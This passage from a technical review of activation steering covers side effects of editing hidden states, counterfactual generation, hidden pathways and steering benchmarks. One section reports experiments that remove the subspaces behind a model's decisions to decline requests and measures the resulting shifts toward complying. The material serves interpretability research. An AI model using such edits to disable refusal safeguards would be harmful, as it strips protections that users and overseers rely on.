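But singular texts may also differ from plural ones in a coordinate that the edit leaves alone. Suppose a third coordinate is 3 in singular texts and 0 in plural ones. The verbs' vectors are 0 in this coordinate, and "quickly" has the vector (1, 1, −1). In unedited singular texts, the third coordinate offsets the second's effect on "quickly", so the word has a probability of 1.7% after both "The kid" and "The kids". Editing "The kids" along the number axis alone produces (1, 1.5, 0). The third coordinate no longer offsets the second, and the probability of "quickly" rises to 25.6%. An edit along the mean difference, (0, 3, 3), would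 change both coordinates and keep the probability at 1.7%. So the direction that separates "walks" from "walk" most cleanly doesn't always have the fewest side effects.

### Suppressing a concept can promote other words

A model called Steerling-8B makes these dot products easy to inspect. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trained it with labels from a library of over 33,000 concepts. Just before the model scores the vocabulary, it writes its hidden state as a sum:

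h = Σ kᵢKᵢ + Σ uⱼUⱼ + ε.

Each Kᵢ is the direction of a named concept, and kᵢ, between 0 and 1, measures how active that concept is. The second sum covers unnamed concepts in the same way, and ε is the remainder. A named concept therefore adds exactly kᵢ(Kᵢ · e_w) to the logit of word w.

One can steer away from a concept by subtracting sK, a multiple of its direction K. This lowers the logit of every word whose dot product with K is positive and raises the logit of every word whose dot product is negative. The experimenter wants both effects when the concept is grammatical number, since a verb that isn't singular should be plural. But a concept such as legal language has no natural opposite, so the words whose logits rise are just those whose vectors happen to point away from it.

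The problem is worst when the concept was hardly present. In an invented example, a concept has an activation of 0.1, and a word's vector has a dot product of −1 with the concept's direction, K. Subtracting 2K raises the word's logit by 2, which multiplies its odds against an unaffected word by 7.4. Subtracting only the 0.1K that is present multiplies the odds by 1.1. A gate that scales the correction by the concept's activation would therefore prevent most of the unwanted increase. It would also keep the edited activation from falling below zero, which never happens in the unedited model.

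Giving each concept its own direction doesn't isolate it from the others. Steerling-8B's training penalises correlation between the named and unnamed parts, but no term in the objective keeps the named concepts at right angles to one another. Madsen and colleagues also describe leakage, in which training the model to predict words makes a concept's activation carry information beyond its label. They counter it by feeding in the true labels instead of the model's own activations during part of the training.

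Before making an edit, an experimenter can use the formula to list the likely side effects by ranking the vocabulary by Kᵢ · e_w. The same method works for any model whose final hidden state is edited along a vector v, with v · e_w replacing Kᵢ · e_w.

### Rerunning a text with the same noise

Comparing whole texts is harder than comparing logits. If the unedited model writes one continuation and the edited model another, the difference may have nothing to do with the edit, because two samples from the same model usually differ as well. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, solve this by holding the randomness fixed. (Ravfogel also led the study of relative clauses in BERT.)

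In Pearl's account of causality, the question of what a particular text would have looked like if the edited model had written it is counterfactual. Answering it takes more than an intervention, which shows only how the edited model behaves in general. The random draws that produced the original text must also be held fixed.

Their method samples words with the Gumbel-max trick, which adds a random number to each word's logit and picks the word with the highest total. Each random number is −log(−log u), where u is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. These numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, so the model picks each word with exactly its softmax probability. Once the numbers are fixed, the model has no randomness left, so any change in the text must come from the edit.

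For a text that already exists, nobody knows which random numbers led to it, but one can draw numbers that are consistent with it. The procedure is as follows:

1. At each position, compute the unedited model's logits from the text so far.
2. Draw a total score for the word that actually comes next, from a Gumbel distribution shifted by log Σ exp(logit), where the sum runs over the vocabulary.
3. For every other word, draw a total from a Gumbel distribution shifted by its own logit, allowing only values below the total from step 2, so that the actual word still wins.
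4. Subtract each word's logit from its total to get its noise.
5. Run the edited model, add the stored noise to its logits, pick the highest total, append that word and repeat. Beyond the end of the original text, use new noise.

In the five-word example, we can calculate exactly what the edited model writes when it uses the same noise as the unedited model. When the unedited model writes "walk", the edited model writes "walks" 69% of the time, "quickly" 26%, "walk" 4% and "goes" 1%. When the unedited model writes "quickly", the edited model always does too. With new noise, the edited model would replace "quickly" 74% of the time, and we might wrongly attribute those changes to the edit.

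Gumbel noise has a general stability property. An edit replaces one word with another only if it multiplies the new word's probability by a larger factor than the old word's.

The word probabilities alone don't determine which counterfactual is correct. Another way to sample is to divide a line from 0 to 1 into one segment per word, each as long as that word's probability, and pick the word whose segment contains a random number. This method produces the same probabilities as sampling with Gumbel noise, but its counterfactuals depend on the arbitrary order of the words. Ravfogel and colleagues defend their choice of Gumbel noise with Thurstone's 1927 model of decisions, in which a person picks the option with the highest sum of a fixed value and independent noise. With three or more options, only Gumbel noise makes this model agree with the softmax. They also cite Chatzi and colleagues (2024),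 who found that counterfactuals from Gumbel noise stayed closer to the original texts than those from the line method. The measured size of a side effect depends partly on the noise model, but comparisons between edits under the same noise are still informative.

### What changed in unrelated text

Ravfogel and colleagues took the first five words of 500 random Wikipedia sentences and had the unedited model continue each with at most 25 tokens. They then generated counterfactual versions of these texts for several edits. Few of the sentences had anything to do with the edits, so a precise edit should have left most of them unchanged.

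The last column of the table shows how many continuations stayed the same among the five randomly chosen pairs of texts that the paper prints for each edit.

| Edit | Model | How it works | Unchanged, of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Louvre moved to Rome | GPT2-XL | MEMIT, a small change to the weights | 4 |
| Koalas moved to New Zealand | GPT2-XL | MEMIT | 4 |
| Male to female | GPT2-XL | MiMiC, a linear map applied to hidden states | 0 |
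| Male to female | Llama-3-8B | MiMiC | 0 |
| More truthful answers | Llama-3-8B | a shift in the outputs of attention | 0 |
| Following instructions | Llama-3-8B | further training | 0 |

Over all 500 sentences, the two MEMIT edits changed the texts least, with a normalised edit distance of 10–15%. This metric counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other and adjusts for length.

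The changes after gender steering are hard to connect with gender. In Llama-3-8B's output, the location of a moth species changed from Sri Lanka to New Guinea. In GPT2-XL's, the source of pressure on the Belfast Agreement changed from the Irish government and Brussels to the Irish and British governments. One early difference changes the input for every later step, so the edit distance can be large even if the edit directly altered only one word.

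MiMiC is a broader edit than the one-dimensional edits of verb number. It maps one group's hidden states so that their mean and covariance match the other group's, which can change many directions at once. Ravfogel and colleagues estimated the map from 15,000 pairs of male and female biographies of professors, and applied it at layer 16 to every token, whether or not the text was about a person. Their results show that a linear edit can have wide side effects, but not how large the side effects of editing a single direction for verb number would be.

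In five example biographies from GPT2-XL, the edit also failed to turn male into female as intended. It never changed "he" or "his" to "she" or "her". One education researcher became a microbiologist, but the pronoun stayed "his". A neuroscientist moved from Chicago to Bern, and the pronoun changed from "she" to "he". Five examples are too few to estimate a success rate, and preliminary experiments at the same layer had looked promising. Still, a large change in the text clearly doesn't show that the intended change has happened.

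For the Louvre edit, Ravfogel and colleagues also looked at 75 sentences that originally placed the museum in Paris. Of the counterfactual versions, 54.6% placed it in Rome and the rest still placed it in Paris. The edit also changed other details. For instance, a text in which Bernard le Gendre founded the Louvre in 1308 became one in which Pope Hadrian founded it in 1108.

They attribute such changes either to the edit's side effects or to accidental associations between a city and the words that usually follow it. But the founder may not need to stay the same, because a museum in Rome is more likely to have been founded by a pope. Similarly, changing a Spanish noun from masculine to feminine made some adjectives more likely than others. The edit distance measures how much changed, whether the changes are sensible consequences or errors, so someone still has to judge which ones were wrong.

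### Overlap between behaviours

If two concepts share some directions, removing one concept should affect the other. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, tested how well this overlap predicts side effects in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They studied sycophancy and several categories of request that a model may decline, such as requests for copyrighted material.

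For each category, they used pairs of prompts that push the model towards opposite decisions and computed the difference between the two hidden states. They took the two directions in which these differences vary most as the category's subspace. For two subspaces with k directions each, their measure of overlap is

overlap = (1/k) Σ cos² θᵢ.

The θᵢ are the principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other, and the next is the smallest among directions at right angles to that pair. The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces, 0 for subspaces at right angles, and 0.5 for two planes that share one line and are otherwise at right angles. When each subspace is a single direction, the overlap is the squared cosine of the angle between them. In the earlier invented data, the mean difference δ has an overlap of 0.74 with the number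 axis and 0.26 with the lemma axis.

Sharma and colleagues then projected out one category's subspace and measured how much this changed the log odds between declining and complying for every category. The table gives averages over the last 12 layers of three of the models.

| Model | Overlap between categories | Change in the same category | Average change in other categories | Change after removing a random subspace |
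|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.67 | 4.06 | 3.71 | 0.013 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.27 | 5.03 | 4.73 | 0.025 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.33 | 3.11 | 2.99 | 0.021 |

The side effects were over 90% as large as the intended effect in all three models. Deleting random two-dimensional subspaces had almost no effect, so the damage depends on which directions are deleted. Gemma has the lowest overlap in the table but the largest side effects, which suggests that overlap doesn't reliably predict side effects.

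The correlation between the overlap of two categories and the size of the side effect was 0.43 in Llama, 0.16 in Gemma and 0.21 in Mistral, so even in Llama, overlap accounts for less than a fifth of the variation. In the larger models, it was about 0.35 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 0.21 for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, while the 24-billion-parameter Mistral followed a different pattern.

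Overlap also can't explain why side effects depend on which of two subspaces is removed, because the overlap is the same either way. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the subspace for deceptive requests strongly changed the model's decisions about explicit content, but removing the subspace for explicit content had little effect on its decisions about deceptive requests.

The logit formula shows how such an asymmetry can arise. Suppose A has the direction (1, 0) and B the direction (0.6, 0.8), so their overlap is 0.36. Let the vectors of the two possible answers differ by (4, −3). In a text about B with the state (1.2, 1.6), removing A's direction lowers the log odds between the answers by 4.8. In a text about A with the state (2, 0), removing B's direction leaves the log odds unchanged, because B's direction is at right angles to the difference between the answers. The side effect depends on how far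 the state lies along the removed direction and on how strongly that direction affects the log odds.

Sharma and colleagues propose a similar explanation. They measure the angle between a category's subspace and a "decision subspace", the two directions that correlate most with the model's decision. Their main results link smaller angles to larger side effects, but they report the opposite in several cases for the larger models. The angle is plausibly part of the explanation, but it doesn't yet predict side effects reliably.

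Another reason for the weak correlations may be that Sharma and colleagues removed the decision subspace before they measured overlap but left it in when they made the edits. The edits could therefore have affected every category through shared decision directions that the overlap score doesn't include. This would also explain why the intended effects and the side effects were so similar in size. Editing only the decision subspace and comparing the result with the table would show how much of the damage comes from it.

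The subspace estimates are also noisy. When Sharma and colleagues resampled their examples and estimated the same category's subspace again, the overlap between estimates was 0.69 in Llama-3-8B, 0.40 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.33 in Mistral-7B. In Llama and Mistral, different categories overlap about as much, although the resampling used one layer and the table's figures for different categories average over twelve. A noisy measure of overlap would correlate only weakly with side effects even if the true overlap strongly affected them.

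Removing more directions made the edits less selective. In one layer of Gemma-2-9B, removing one direction changed the target category by 2.1 and the others by 1.2 on average. Removing two changed them by 4.3 and 3.8, and removing three by 4.2 and 5.1. Sharma and colleagues preferred two directions because removing one had a weak effect, but someone who mainly wants to avoid side effects might choose one.

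### Hidden states that no text produces

An edit can also create a hidden state that the model would never compute from a text, such as (1, 1.5, 0) in the example with "quickly". Researchers who use edits to study how the model works may learn little from its response to such a state about how it normally chooses a word.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that it is hard to keep edited states within the range of natural ones. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), two states on the edge of the disc, gives (1, 1), which lies outside it, 1.41 from the centre. They prove that the same can happen with any shape except a box whose sides run along the axes. The do-intervention combines states in this way,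 joining the concept part of one to the non-concept part of another.

In tests on trained networks, edited states differed from natural ones by more than natural states differed among themselves. This held for three common methods: shifts by a mean difference, reconstructions by sparse autoencoders, and a version of DAS.

A small constructed network shows how such edits can mislead. Its three units pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero. The network assigns a state to class A if the units' outputs sum to more than zero, and to class B otherwise. Each class has two natural states. To turn a B state into an A state, the experimenter adds the difference between the class means, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

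| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A, second: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B, first: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, second: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, first, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B, second, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both edits succeed, but the first works only through unit 3, which is inactive in every natural state. Grant and colleagues call this a hidden pathway. An experimenter who saw only the output would conclude that the mean difference captures how the network recognises class A. Moving the edited state to the nearest mixture of natural A states would remove the effect. That mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two A states, and the network assigns it to class B, so an average of natural states can behave differently from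 all of them.

An unnatural state can also cause changes that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and an input that represents the context to the network. The edited first B state belongs to class A when the context value is below 0.75, but switches to C between 0.75 and 1, although no natural state would do so at those values. Testing an edit on one set of sentences can't rule out such a change on others.

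Editing the final hidden state can't activate a hidden pathway of this kind, because no layers follow that state. Guerner and colleagues' edits of verb number therefore avoid this problem, but an unnatural final state can still produce an unnatural mix of word probabilities, as with "quickly".

### When an unnatural state does no harm

Grant and colleagues don't conclude that every unnatural state invalidates an experiment. If an edit moves the state in a direction that the next layer multiplies by zero, the layer's output doesn't change. Similarly, if the later layers use only the sign of the number coordinate, swapping a value of 0.5 for 2.5 might create a combination that never occurs in any text, but the model would still treat the subject as singular.

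Whether a departure is harmless also depends on what the researcher claims. If an edit changes the values inside a layer but not the final output, it is harmless to a claim about the output but not to a claim about how that layer works. Sometimes a researcher wants an unnatural state, for instance to check that the model does not use a direction.

One remedy, also the idea behind MANCE, is to keep edited states close to natural ones. Grant and colleagues add a term to the training of DAS that pulls each edited state towards the average of natural states with the wanted values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small weight on this term made the edited states more natural without lowering the success rate. In an artificial task, training on this term alone reduced the distance between edited and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007. The resulting directions also worked better on classes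 outside the training set. But they warn that hidden pathways may remain even when the distance is smaller.

### Detecting a success that uses the wrong pathway

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) gives strong evidence for that warning. Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. The units in these pathways are inactive on every test prompt but can activate when an edit pushes the model into an unusual state. By switching the units off, Liu and Chen could tell whether an edit had succeeded only because of them. They ran about 1.4 million edits on two tasks, choosing the verb's number ("The keys near the cabinet") and choosing between "he" and "she" ("The king from Paris said that").

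The first test was whether the distance from the edited state to the nearest natural state reveals that a successful edit relied on the wrong, planted pathway. On the gender task, the distance had an AUROC between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is chance, so edits that relied on a planted pathway were usually closer to natural states than those that didn't. The AUROC never exceeded 0.62 on either task, so being close to a natural state isn't enough to show that an edit used the right pathway.

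Their own test looks at the later layers instead. It works as follows:

1. Record the range of values that each later unit takes in unedited runs that end in the same answer.
2. Repeat the edited run, but force every later unit to stay within its range.
3. Measure how much of the preference for the answer disappears.

This test reached an AUROC of 0.82 or more when the planted pathway pushed single units outside their usual range. It did much worse when each unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, with AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models. Adjusting the combinations as well raised the AUROC to 0.73–0.85 in the Pythia models, but left it at 0.48 for gender in Qwen2.5-7B.

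The DAS results support the earlier suspicion that a search for large effects will use any route it finds. Liu and Chen trained DAS on gender in models with easily detected planted pathways. Those pathways supplied more than half of the preference in 81–100% of DAS's successes. In GPT-2, penalizing unusual activity in the later layers lowered that share of successes from nearly all to under 5%.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, which contain no planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on units outside their usual range. The share was much higher in a test of Qwen2.5-7B. Liu and Chen barred DAS from the direction it would normally find and from the main directions in which the states vary, to see whether it would still succeed. At the last position in the text, about 30% of its successes on verb number depended on such units. Few experimenters would restrict a search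 in this way, so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary edits of verb number. The test can also miss pathways in which every unit stays within its usual range, so the low figures for GPT-2 and Pythia don't show that those models have none.

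## Editing every step of a longer text

Most of the tests so far ask for a single word. A user who wants a cheerful review or a poem about baseball needs an edit that works for a whole passage. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities at each step,

P(x₁ … x_n) = Π P(x_t | x₁ … x_{t−1}),

and an edit that stays switched on changes every factor. It also changes them indirectly, because each word the model picks becomes part of the text it reads next.

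Small side effects add up over a longer text. If an edit raises the probability of an unwanted word from 0.1% to 1% at every step, the chance that the word appears at least once in 128 tokens rises from 12% to 72%, assuming the steps are independent. In practice they aren't, and one odd word can lead to more.

Grammatical number is also a poor target for an edit applied at every step. "The kids walk while their mother sleeps" needs a plural verb and then a singular one, so an edit that always pushes toward the singular would make the first verb wrong. Experiments on longer texts therefore mostly study topics and tone.

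### What an edit leaves behind

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) explains that each position can draw only on itself and the positions before it. Its vectors therefore stay the same as the text grows, so the model doesn't recompute them for each new token. It can store what attention needs from them and reuse it.

An edit to the final hidden state does not change this store. If it makes the model write "walks" after "The kids", the stored vectors for "kids" are still those of a plural noun, and the edit affects later text only through the word "walks". An edit at layer 10 changes what the layers above it store for that position, and later positions can read the result even after the editing stops. If the experimenter edits every position, the edit affects a new word both directly and through attention to earlier edited positions. An edit strength that suits the first word may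 therefore be too high for the fiftieth.

### Words of several tokens

Guerner and colleagues edit only the first token of a verb, which leaves the number undecided for a verb split into several tokens, such as "disambiguates". The ending "s" then competes with every token that could start the next word, and their results don't show whether the number direction also works in the middle of a word. When the singular and plural forms start with different tokens, the unedited model completes the word, so the test can't show whether continuing the edit would damage the ending or the rest of the sentence.

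Newer work has the same gap. In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) adjusted a small set of coordinates in the outputs of attention heads, each by its own amount. They tested this on 12 short tasks, such as translating a word into French or naming a country's capital. With 64 coordinates, average accuracy was between 86% and 98%, depending on the model and the kind of task. But they counted an answer of several tokens as correct if its first token was right.

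### Where to edit, and how strongly

Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, compared many settings for an edit that works on many directions at once. They scored each setting by its win ratio, the share of prompts for which a classifier detects more of the target concept in the edited output than in the unedited one. An edit with no effect should score about 0.5. The table shows their results for sentiment in Gemma-2-2B.

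| Choice | Option | Best setting | Median setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | residual stream | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| | attention output | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| Positions | last token | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| | all tokens | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| Duration | once | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| | every generated token | 0.80 | 0.50 |

No median win ratio exceeds 0.50, so a typical setting did no better than leaving the model alone. The best settings' scores are also inflated because those settings were selected from a large search. On 500 new prompts, the win ratio was 0.68. Editing every generated token improved the median, but a single edit reached about the same peak. A single edit can do this because its effects persist in the stored vectors.

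There is no agreed best layer to edit. She, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, got better results in higher layers and edited the top ten. Ernst and colleagues found most of the useful coordinates for steering longer answers in the middle-to-late layers. But in the AxBench results below, the mean difference worked better at the earlier of two layers in both models.

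A stronger edit can bring out the concept more but make the text less fluent. In *Beyond Single Concept Vector*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) asked a chat version of Llama 2 for angry film reviews and added a direction for joy taken from a linear probe. As they increased the strength, GPT-4o's rating of the reviews for joyfulness rose from 0.84 to 3.02 and then fell to 2.08, while its rating for repetition and chaos rose from 4.36 to 6.34.

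### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The concepts came from descriptions of sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that included it, and the Gemma model supplied 72 ordinary responses. The edited model then answered ten instructions at each of 14 strengths, in up to 128 tokens per answer. *AxBench* used five of the instructions to choose the strength for each concept and the other five to score the model at that strength.

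GPT-4o-mini also acted as the judge. It gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

or zero if any of the three is zero. An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5, but one with 2, 2 and 0 scores nothing. This prevents a method from winning by repeating "Golden Gate Bridge" forever.

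The table gives the steering scores at two layers of each model. The last column shows how well each method detects the concept in a text, measured by average AUROC.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 | – |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – | – |
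| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.938 |
| Mean difference | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.940 |

LoRA trains small additions to the model's weights, and LoReFT trains an edit of its hidden states in a few dimensions. Wu and colleagues count both as fine-tuning. Their own method, ReFT-r1, learns a single direction that detects the concept and, when added to the hidden states, makes the example responses more probable.

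Prompting and LoReFT steer about equally well in the smaller model, but prompting is far ahead in the larger one. The probe detects concepts almost perfectly but hardly steers at all, which is the clearest evidence here that a direction can be good for detecting a concept and still be poor for steering.

The score for the mean difference may understate what a cleaner estimate could do. GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts with the concept and Gemma wrote those without it, so the difference between the two averages also includes differences between the two models' writing styles. This tilts the estimate, as the lemma did in the invented data on verb number.

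### Whether the ranking has held up

Jørgensen and Hansen present their 2026 study as a partial rebuttal. They looked for autoencoder features whose activity matched the tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches for each forum. In Gemma-2-9B, features from several forums scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but still below prompting, which also improved with the simpler labels.

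This result shows that many of the features can steer well and that poor labels explain part of their failure in AxBench. It doesn't show that an autoencoder has a good feature for every concept a user might request, because the search started from the features that matched best. Jørgensen and Hansen also chose a separate strength for each feature. They describe this as a departure from AxBench, but Wu and colleagues report also choosing a strength for each concept.

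Edits trained directly on the wanted responses have come closer to fine-tuning. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports 0.867 for a trained "shift adapter" and 0.914 for LoRA on the 500 concepts in Gemma-2-2B. The gap is small but unlikely to be due to chance (interval 0.021 to 0.072). Both scores are well above the LoRA scores in the table, so differences in training clearly affect the results, and neither score can safely be compared with the original score for prompting.

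Ernst and colleagues matched recent steering methods on AxBench when they edited as many coordinates as the hidden state has. Editing about a thousand worked as well. With 64, performance dropped to the level of older methods that change the whole vector.

Prompting still leads despite these results. Jørgensen and Hansen consider the comparison somewhat unfair because developers train these models to follow instructions, but a user choosing a method has no reason to correct for that. The evidence comes from Gemma 2 models with 2 or 9 billion parameters. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) points out that AxBench tests steering only in English.

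### How much the effect varies between inputs

Many of the answers included in the AxBench averages failed completely. An answer scores at least 1 if it gets at least one point on each of the three criteria, and 0 otherwise. The mean difference averaged 0.239 over all four columns, so at least 76% of its answers scored zero.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues had already examined this problem in *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024). They added mean-difference vectors to chat models and measured the effect on each multiple-choice question separately. The effect varied greatly between questions about the same concept, and on some it was the opposite of what was intended. Part of the variation came from irrelevant features of the question, such as which letter marked the wanted answer. The vectors often worked with new prompts, but for several concepts a reasonable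 change to the prompt's wording made them fail.

Under the logit formula, adding a fixed vector to the final hidden state shifts the log odds between two words by the same amount in every text. Whether the preferred word changes depends on how strong the old preference was. The shift can therefore vary in size or reverse direction only if the edit is made earlier and later layers process it.

In newer work, She et al. found that concepts also differ in when and how reliably they can be steered. They added emotion directions to saved versions of one model from different stages of its training. Adding the anger direction had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, when the effect rose sharply. Prompting could make the model express anger earlier in training than editing could. Sadness, surprise and disgust became steerable later and less reliably. However, the study used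 one strength and the same ten layers for all six emotions, so some of the weaker results may reflect unsuitable settings.

*Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) steers answers towards levels of Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of thinking skills used in education. On the AxBench scale, its method scored 1.399 for "evaluate" but only 0.764 for "create". Every method it tested stayed below 0.51 for "remember", which requires the model to stop elaborating. A method's average score is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will work on a new concept.

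### More than one direction

If a single direction is unreliable, a concept may need several. Zhao and colleagues trained 1,000 probes for each concept, each on a different random sample of texts, and fitted a Gaussian distribution to the probes' directions. They call the result a Gaussian concept subspace. Directions near its centre are meant to represent the concept best, so the researchers sampled within one to five standard deviations of it.

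For steering, though, they averaged the samples from each range and added the average as a single vector. The samples scatter evenly around the centre, so with enough of them, every average should lie close to it however wide the range, and the five versions of the edit should be nearly the same. Their scores differ, but without a pattern. At a strength of 0.064, the narrowest range scored 2.98 for joyfulness and the range of four standard deviations scored 2.22. At 0.074, they scored 1.78 and 2.72 respectively.

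The best result from the narrowest range was about as joyful as the best from a single probe trained on all the data (2.98 against 3.02), and had less repetition and chaos (4.86 against 5.92). The scores fluctuate enough that this advantage is uncertain. If it is real, it comes from averaging many probes, so it isn't evidence for or against using extra dimensions.

Conceptors do use many dimensions. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues take the hidden states of 200 sentences, half from each end of a scale such as negative to positive, and compute

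R = average of hhᵀ, C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹.

Multiplying a state by C shrinks each of its main directions by the factor s / (s + α⁻²), where s is the average squared coordinate of the training states in that direction. With α = 10, a direction with s = 1 keeps 99% of its length and one with s = 0.01 keeps half. The edit either replaces h with βCh or mixes the two:

h′ = (1 − β)h + βCh.

Unlike erasure, which removes the concept, a conceptor is supposed to keep it and weaken everything else. But it isn't clear that the directions it keeps belong to the concept. At α = 10, the factors for Gemma-2-2B add up to between 196 and 198. The maximum for 200 sentences is 200, although the hidden state has 2,304 dimensions. The conceptor therefore keeps nearly every direction in which the training states extend, including those for topic and sentence structure.

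A conceptor's factors are never negative, so Ch can't reverse a coordinate along one of the main directions. A number coordinate of −1.5 might shrink to −1.4, but it would never become +1.5. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues argue that a conceptor can achieve any effect of an added vector because its subspace contains most of the usual mean difference, but that doesn't make a reversal possible. In a test with political questions, the conceptor raised the probability of left-leaning answers from 0.64 to 0.80 in a model that already preferred them.

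On the 500 new prompts, the conceptor had a win ratio of 0.68 for sentiment in Gemma-2-2B and 0.72 in the 9B version, compared with 0.56 and 0.61 for the better of two added vectors. For political content and depressive language, the conceptor's advantage was between 2 and 9 points, and the smaller gaps could be due to chance. One added vector was the average of all the training states, and the other was that average minus the average for random sentences. Neither was the usual mean difference between the two ends of the scale.

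The conceptor's mixed form also produced more stable outputs. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues call a setting degenerate if its outputs are on average more than twice as long as the unedited ones, which usually means the model is repeating itself. For the conceptor, 13% of settings were degenerate in the mixed form and 38% with full replacement, compared with 30% and 58% for the two added vectors. Full replacement had a higher median win ratio than the mixed form, so even with many dimensions the experimenter has to trade strength against fluency.

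### Swapping a concept of several tokens

Some concepts, such as "black hole", take several tokens to name. Adding the vectors of "black" and "hole" ignores word order, so "hole black" would get the same sum. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) instead puts the whole phrase into a fixed prompt, followed by a neutral sentence about Paris. It averages the model's hidden states over that sentence, after subtracting what those positions normally contain, and uses the result as the concept's direction.

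To check the method, they split 500 single-token words into two pieces, such as "air" and "port". The direction computed from the pieces matched the original word's direction best in at least 98% of cases. The first piece alone, or the average of the two, did so in at most 67%.

They then tested whether these directions affect the answer. In one example, the text describes the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. To answer "event horizon", the model has to use the concept of a black hole, which the text doesn't name. The swap removes the unnamed concept's direction at middle layers and adds the direction of another concept, whose answer is known. They tested 1,200 pairs of texts, both ways.

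The table gives the percentage of clean swaps, in which the new answer enters the model's ten most likely answers and the old one drops out of them. The directions used for these swaps come from J-lens, a linear estimate of how a change at one layer affects the final hidden state.

| Edit | 8B Llama 3.1 | 12B Gemma 3 | 14B Qwen3 | 27B Qwen3.6 | 70B Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove old, add new | 38.2 | 44.2 | 41.9 | 15.7 | 59.0 |
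| Add new only | 22.2 | 31.8 | 24.8 | 6.8 | 54.9 |
| Remove old only | 1.7 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Add a random direction | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

The second row is the fair comparison, because the random directions had the same size as the real ones but removed nothing. The difference is still large in every model, which is good evidence that the directions carry the right content. As in the language edits, removing the old value made the new one more effective.

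Most swaps failed in four of the five models, even by the lenient standard of a place among the top ten. The test also concerns a concept the model uses on the way to its answer. It doesn't show that an edit can make a model write a phrase of several tokens correctly, so the question about "disambiguates" remains open.

### Reweighting the words instead

FUDGE, the method of Yang and Klein (2021) that Guerner and colleagues contrast with the do-intervention, never touches the hidden state. A separate classifier reads an unfinished text and estimates the probability that the finished text will have a property a, such as a formal tone. At each step, FUDGE multiplies the model's probability for a word by the classifier's estimate for the text with that word added:

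P(x_t | x₁ … x_{t−1}, a) ∝ P(x_t | x₁ … x_{t−1}) P(a | x₁ … x_t).

In the five-word example from the previous section, let the property be a singular verb. Suppose the classifier assigns a 99% probability of a singular verb to "walks" and "goes", 1% to "walk" and "go", and 50% to "quickly", because the verb after an adverb could still be singular or plural.

| Word | Unedited | Number direction set to +1.5 | FUDGE |
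|---|---|---|---|
| walks | 4.6% | 69.6% | 70.9% |
| walk | 92.0% | 3.5% | 14.4% |
| goes | 0.1% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| go | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| quickly | 1.7% | 25.6% | 13.2% |

"Quickly" still becomes more likely, because "walk" loses most of its probability, but its probability now falls relative to that of "walks". FUDGE preserves the ratio between two words' probabilities if the classifier rates the words equally, whereas an edit of the final hidden state preserves it if their vectors lie equally far along v, whether or not that has anything to do with grammatical number.

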